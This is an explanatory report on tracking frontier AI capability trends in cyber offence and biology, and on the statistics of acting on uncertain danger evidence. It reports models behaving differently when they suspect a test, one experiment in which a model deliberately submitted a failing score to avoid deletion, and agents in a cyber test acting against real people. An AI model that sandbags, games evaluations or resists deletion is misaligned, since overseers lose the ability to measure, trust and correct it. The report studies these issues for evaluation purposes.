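Other measurements also show fast growth in recent years. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks that models complete with 80% reliability has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, conducted with ten professional security experts, that found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. All three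 estimates use METR's approach and many of the same models, so they are not independent, but they use different tasks.

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. This keeps results comparable over time, but newer models benefit more from a larger budget, so the limit probably makes the trend look too shallow. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on simulated networks and reports that performance rose with the logarithm of the computation allowed, with no sign of a plateau.

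Removing the limit would not help, because models then succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, including one that takes an expert 12 hours. The series therefore ran out of hard tasks in spring 2026, just when people wanted to know whether the trend had changed.

### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

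Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April because of what its system card called a "large increase in capabilities". Two analyses of public test results differed on how large the increase was.

*How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May, estimated that Mythos Preview's cyber abilities were 0.75 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% chance that the lead was under 2.6 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated a lead of 7 months, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the two estimates were 1.4 and 3 months, which agree within their errors. For Mythos Preview, the ranges don't overlap, so the disagreement must come mainly from differences in data and methods.

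Part of it comes from which version of the model was tested. AISI and Microsoft first tested an early version, and the blog post relied on their results. That version completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and never completed a harder simulation called Cooling Tower. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Neither gain is statistically significant by itself (p-values 0.37 and 0.21), but Epoch AI found the April version much stronger across its whole index.

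The choice of tests matters at least as much. On CyberGym, where models must use known flaws to crash programs, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, both close to the trend. According to the blog post, this is the strongest evidence against a jump. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is almost saturated, because the test's instructions don't make clear that a model must use one particular flaw. Epoch AI's index also includes two newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Mythos Preview made some of its largest gains.

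The two analyses also combine tests differently. The blog post takes the median lead across tests, which changes little if only a minority of them show a large jump. If a model's leads on five tests were 0, 0, 1, 8 and 10 months, the median would be 1 month and the average 3.8. The median protects against a single faulty test, but it would also hide a real advance that only the two hardest tests could detect.

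On one programming test, SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview was ten months ahead of the trend. The blog post gives a good reason to doubt this lead. OpenAI had found at least 82 of the test's 500 problems to be flawed, which suggests a fair maximum of about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it may have memorised some answers. A lead can therefore be large because the test is faulty, or small because the test is saturated.

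Epoch AI has the better evidence for a jump in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), because it used the April version and tests on which scores could still rise. The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in their software than in an average month of 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so the organisations were also looking much harder. Mythos Preview found only one new flaw, a minor one, in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched.

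Even a seven-month lead would not show that progress had accelerated, because a single model's results could reflect either a one-time jump or a faster rate of progress. AISI needed harder tests and results from later models to tell the two apart.

### Harder tests and missing models

AISI has since built harder simulated networks. In December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's most difficult network, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

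GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies a success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. But that figure applies only to the test conditions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had no security team, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. If the error affected every run, repeating the test can't correct for it.

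AISI calls the results a rapid advance since April. That is a reasonable description of what models can now do, but the change from no successes to all successes doesn't measure how fast they improved. An all-or-nothing test can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, and AISI has no earlier results on this network to establish a trend.

The series also has gaps. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened controls on internet access before resuming most of its work around the start of October. If agents now have less access to online tools, that alone may lower their scores.

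*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which left another gap in the test results. Such gaps matter most when the missing models are among the strongest, because the remaining results then understate frontier capabilities.

The time lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, depends less on the scale of the tests. In July, AISI put the lag in cyber ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. It still depends on the type of test, since the best open-weight model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. The lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can use similar abilities without a company's safeguards.

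### Biology scores and the trial with novices

Scores on biology tests have also risen steeply. On one set of more than 280 open questions, experts with PhDs score 38%. According to AISI, models scored 40% below the experts in 2022 and 60% above them in 2025, so their scores rose from about 23% to about 61%.

This test was not yet saturated in 2025, but models were already outscoring experts. The comparison had therefore lost its main use, which was to give some reassurance that models could add little to a trained person's knowledge. A high score still does not prove that a model is dangerous, because answering questions is not the same as working in a laboratory.

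AISI ran a more practical test, asking people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for people using AI as for people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). At that ratio, if 20% would succeed without AI, about 54% would succeed with it. But writing feasible instructions is only part of the work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices on the practical work itself. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

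The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of 0.76. The difference is not significant, but the results are compatible with anything from AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

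Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of 2.1. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.25. Both forecasts overestimated how many people would finish, but the results can't rule out either ratio. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

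Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a model that pooled all five tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). However, Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

These results are consistent with the rise in test scores. A model's answers can improve every year while beginners still fail because they lack practical skill or don't know what to ask. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do a step by hand. The trial measured the benefit of AI at only one point in time, so it can't show whether that benefit is growing.

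Detecting such a trend would take a large change. Suppose somebody repeats the trial with newer models and again finds that five of the 76 people without AI succeed. For the increase in AI's benefit to be statistically significant, about 20 of the 77 people with AI would have to succeed, compared with four in the first trial.

The result also doesn't describe today's models. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher than GPT-5 on the ECI, and Epoch AI's change of method explains only a small part of the difference. Users may also have become more skilled. No one knows how much these changes help beginners in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

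### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it cheats or ignores a restriction. Their results are harder to compare over time if newer models suspect more often that they are in a test. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

measured rate = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₂.

Here q is the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, r₁ is how often it misbehaves in those cases, and r₂ is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose r₁ stays at 2% and r₂ stays at 10%. If q rises from 30% to 90%, the measured rate falls from 7.6% to 2.8%. The model appears much safer, although its behaviour in real use may not have changed.

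AI models now often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment test. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed this or how often the suspicion changed its behaviour.

Different measures of a model's suspicion that it is being tested can also show opposite trends. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An analyst who counted only these mentions would conclude that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

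Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found signs that suspicion of being tested affected the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic didn't report whether the effect made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the trend for the effect.

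In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying it was part of a test of behaviour. The sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the models was therefore 23 percentage points without the sentence and 46 with it. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but it shows that the wording of a test can double the apparent improvement from one model to the next.

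Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect explanations moved the results in opposite directions.

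A fixed correction is therefore impossible, because the size and direction of the bias depend on the model and on how it interprets the test's purpose. Comparing each new model's test results with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, at least shows whether the gap is changing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of evidence from fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that look for bad behaviour.

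A model that suspected it was being tested could also distort capability trends by deliberately doing badly. In 2025, AISI found that models could sometimes do this when asked, but saw no evidence that they tried it on their own. IAPS describes a later experiment in which a model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Capability scores are therefore better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't.

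### How much proof an action needs

Evidence of this quality will seldom make a danger certain. Whether to act also depends on the cost of being wrong.

Let p be the probability that a danger is real. If the authorities act and the danger is not real, they waste an amount C. If they do nothing and it is real, society loses an amount L. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)·C, and the expected cost of waiting is p·L. Acting is better when

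p·L > (1 − p)·C, or p > C/(C + L).

If C is 1 and L is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

This calculation assumes that the action would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, L falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 9%. The threshold also depends on the action's cost, as these invented examples show for a preventable loss of 20.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Act if the probability exceeds |
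|---|---|---|
| Urge companies to fix known security flaws | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Restrict access to a model | 1 | 5% |
| Halt development for a year | 10 | 33% |

The same evidence can therefore justify a minor precaution but not a drastic one. People who ask whether a danger has been proved often demand the same level of proof for every response.

The 5% threshold is the same as the usual significance level only by coincidence. A significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, whereas p is the probability that the danger is real, given all the evidence. Even weak evidence can move p across the threshold. For example, the acceleration alarm of Ho and colleagues multiplies the odds by at most 2.6, which could still raise p from 3% to about 7%.

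A negative result from a weak test changes p just as little. Suppose somebody thought there was a 20% chance that AI doubled a beginner's odds of completing the laboratory tasks. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting this effect, and a 5% chance of a false alarm, then finds nothing significant. The probability falls only to about 14%. (The exact results of the novice trial contain more information than this, because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.)

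The rule has limits. If somebody claims that the possible loss is a million times what would be lost by acting, the threshold falls to one in a million, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. A low threshold also produces many false alarms. If the authorities act on many separate dangers that each have a probability of 1/21, they will be wrong 20 times out of 21 on average.

### Who has to prove what

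Climate scientists have had a related argument over whether to start by assuming no human effect. In 2011, Kevin Trenberth argued that scientists should instead assume a human influence on the weather unless someone could show that there was none. His reason was that the IPCC had already concluded that the planet was warming and that humans were very likely the main cause.

Judith Curry replied that climate scientists should abandon this kind of hypothesis test altogether. Myles Allen rejected both proposals because scientists can still ask useful questions under the traditional assumption, such as whether human influence has more than doubled the risk of a particular flood. Reversing the assumption could also mislead, since global warming makes some events, such as cold spells, less likely.

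In 2018, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian Naomi Oreskes shifted the argument from what scientists know to which mistakes they want to avoid. The usual methods guard mainly against claiming an effect that doesn't exist, but for people who have to prepare for floods or heatwaves, missing a real effect may be worse. Lloyd and Oreskes therefore argued that no single approach is right for every purpose.

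Peter Stott, David Karoly and Francis Zwiers answered an earlier form of this argument in 2017. They agreed that the right starting assumption depends on the context, but denied that assuming a human effect is generally better. They also pointed out that attribution is largely about estimating the size of an effect, which doesn't require choosing either assumption.

The burden of proof matters in the novice trial because the results give no reason to reject either the assumption that AI doesn't help or the assumption that it doubles the success rate. Whichever side has to prove its case therefore loses. If AI made no difference, a trial would need about 500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling.

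The better course is therefore to estimate the effect, as Stott and colleagues suggest, and combine that estimate with the action rule. People will still disagree about the initial probability, since a sceptic will choose a lower one than a worrier, but the disagreement will be explicit and each new result can narrow it.

Repeated false alarms are the strongest practical objection to a low standard of proof. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated 12% to 29% more deaths where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, presumably because people had stopped taking warnings seriously. In the action rule, lost trust adds to C. If a false alarm does 1 unit of direct harm and 2 more through lost trust, the probability needed to justify acting against a loss of 20 rises from 5% to 13%. Inexpensive precautions that attract little attention,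 such as extra testing, avoid most of this harm.

### Monitoring with rules set in advance

Evaluators can limit false alarms without waiting years to reach a conclusion if they decide in advance how they will respond to each result. Abraham Wald developed a method for this in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the analyst recalculates the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under another, and stops when the ratio is high or low enough.

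Suppose evaluators would tolerate a model that completes a simulated attack in 20% of runs, but would restrict one that does so in 60%. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.2, or 3. Each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Wald's limits are approximately

alarm at (1 − β)/α, and all-clear at β/(1 − α),

where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of a miss. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits are 18 and 0.105. Three successes in a row give a ratio of 27 and an alarm, while four failures in a row give 0.06 and an all-clear. The evaluators can check after every run, because the limits already allow for repeated looks. AISI has released a related tool, optstop, which ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough.

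For a trend across many models, analysts can use a cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each month, they measure how many standard deviations the latest reading is above the old trend and subtract 0.5. They add the result to a running total that never falls below zero, and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. The table gives approximate results for a lasting upward jump of one standard deviation.

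| Limit for the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 4 months |
| 3 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8 months |

If a false alarm would do little harm and a missed danger would do a lot, the lower limit is the better choice. The figures assume independent noise and a precisely known trend, so false alarms would be more frequent on real AI data. Analysts should test such a limit on simulated histories with correlated models before relying on it.

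A useful rule also fixes the version of the test, the computing budget and the action that will follow. If a model solves every task, or its developer withholds it from testing, the threshold could count as crossed until better evidence is available. This would put the burden of proof on the developer only where tests cannot show that the model is below the threshold. Publishing the rule lets outsiders see later changes, such as Anthropic's rewording of its acceleration threshold in July 2026.

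### Separating probability from values

Scientists who report on a danger don't have to decide what society should do about it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because accepting a hypothesis means deciding how strong the evidence needs to be, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report the probability and leave the decision to others.

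The IPCC largely follows Jeffrey's advice, using two scales. One defines words for probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The other rates confidence from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well different lines of it agree. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers interpreted the IPCC's probability words as less extreme than intended, and that printing the numbers beside them helped.

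The novice trial's result should be rated for both likelihood and confidence. Its pooled model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task, which is "likely" on the IPCC's scale. Confidence in that figure should be low, because it comes from a single trial and an analysis chosen after the fact.

Whether to act on a possible danger depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, as well as on the danger's probability. A danger with a probability of 7% is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but it is still likely enough to act on if missing it would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm.
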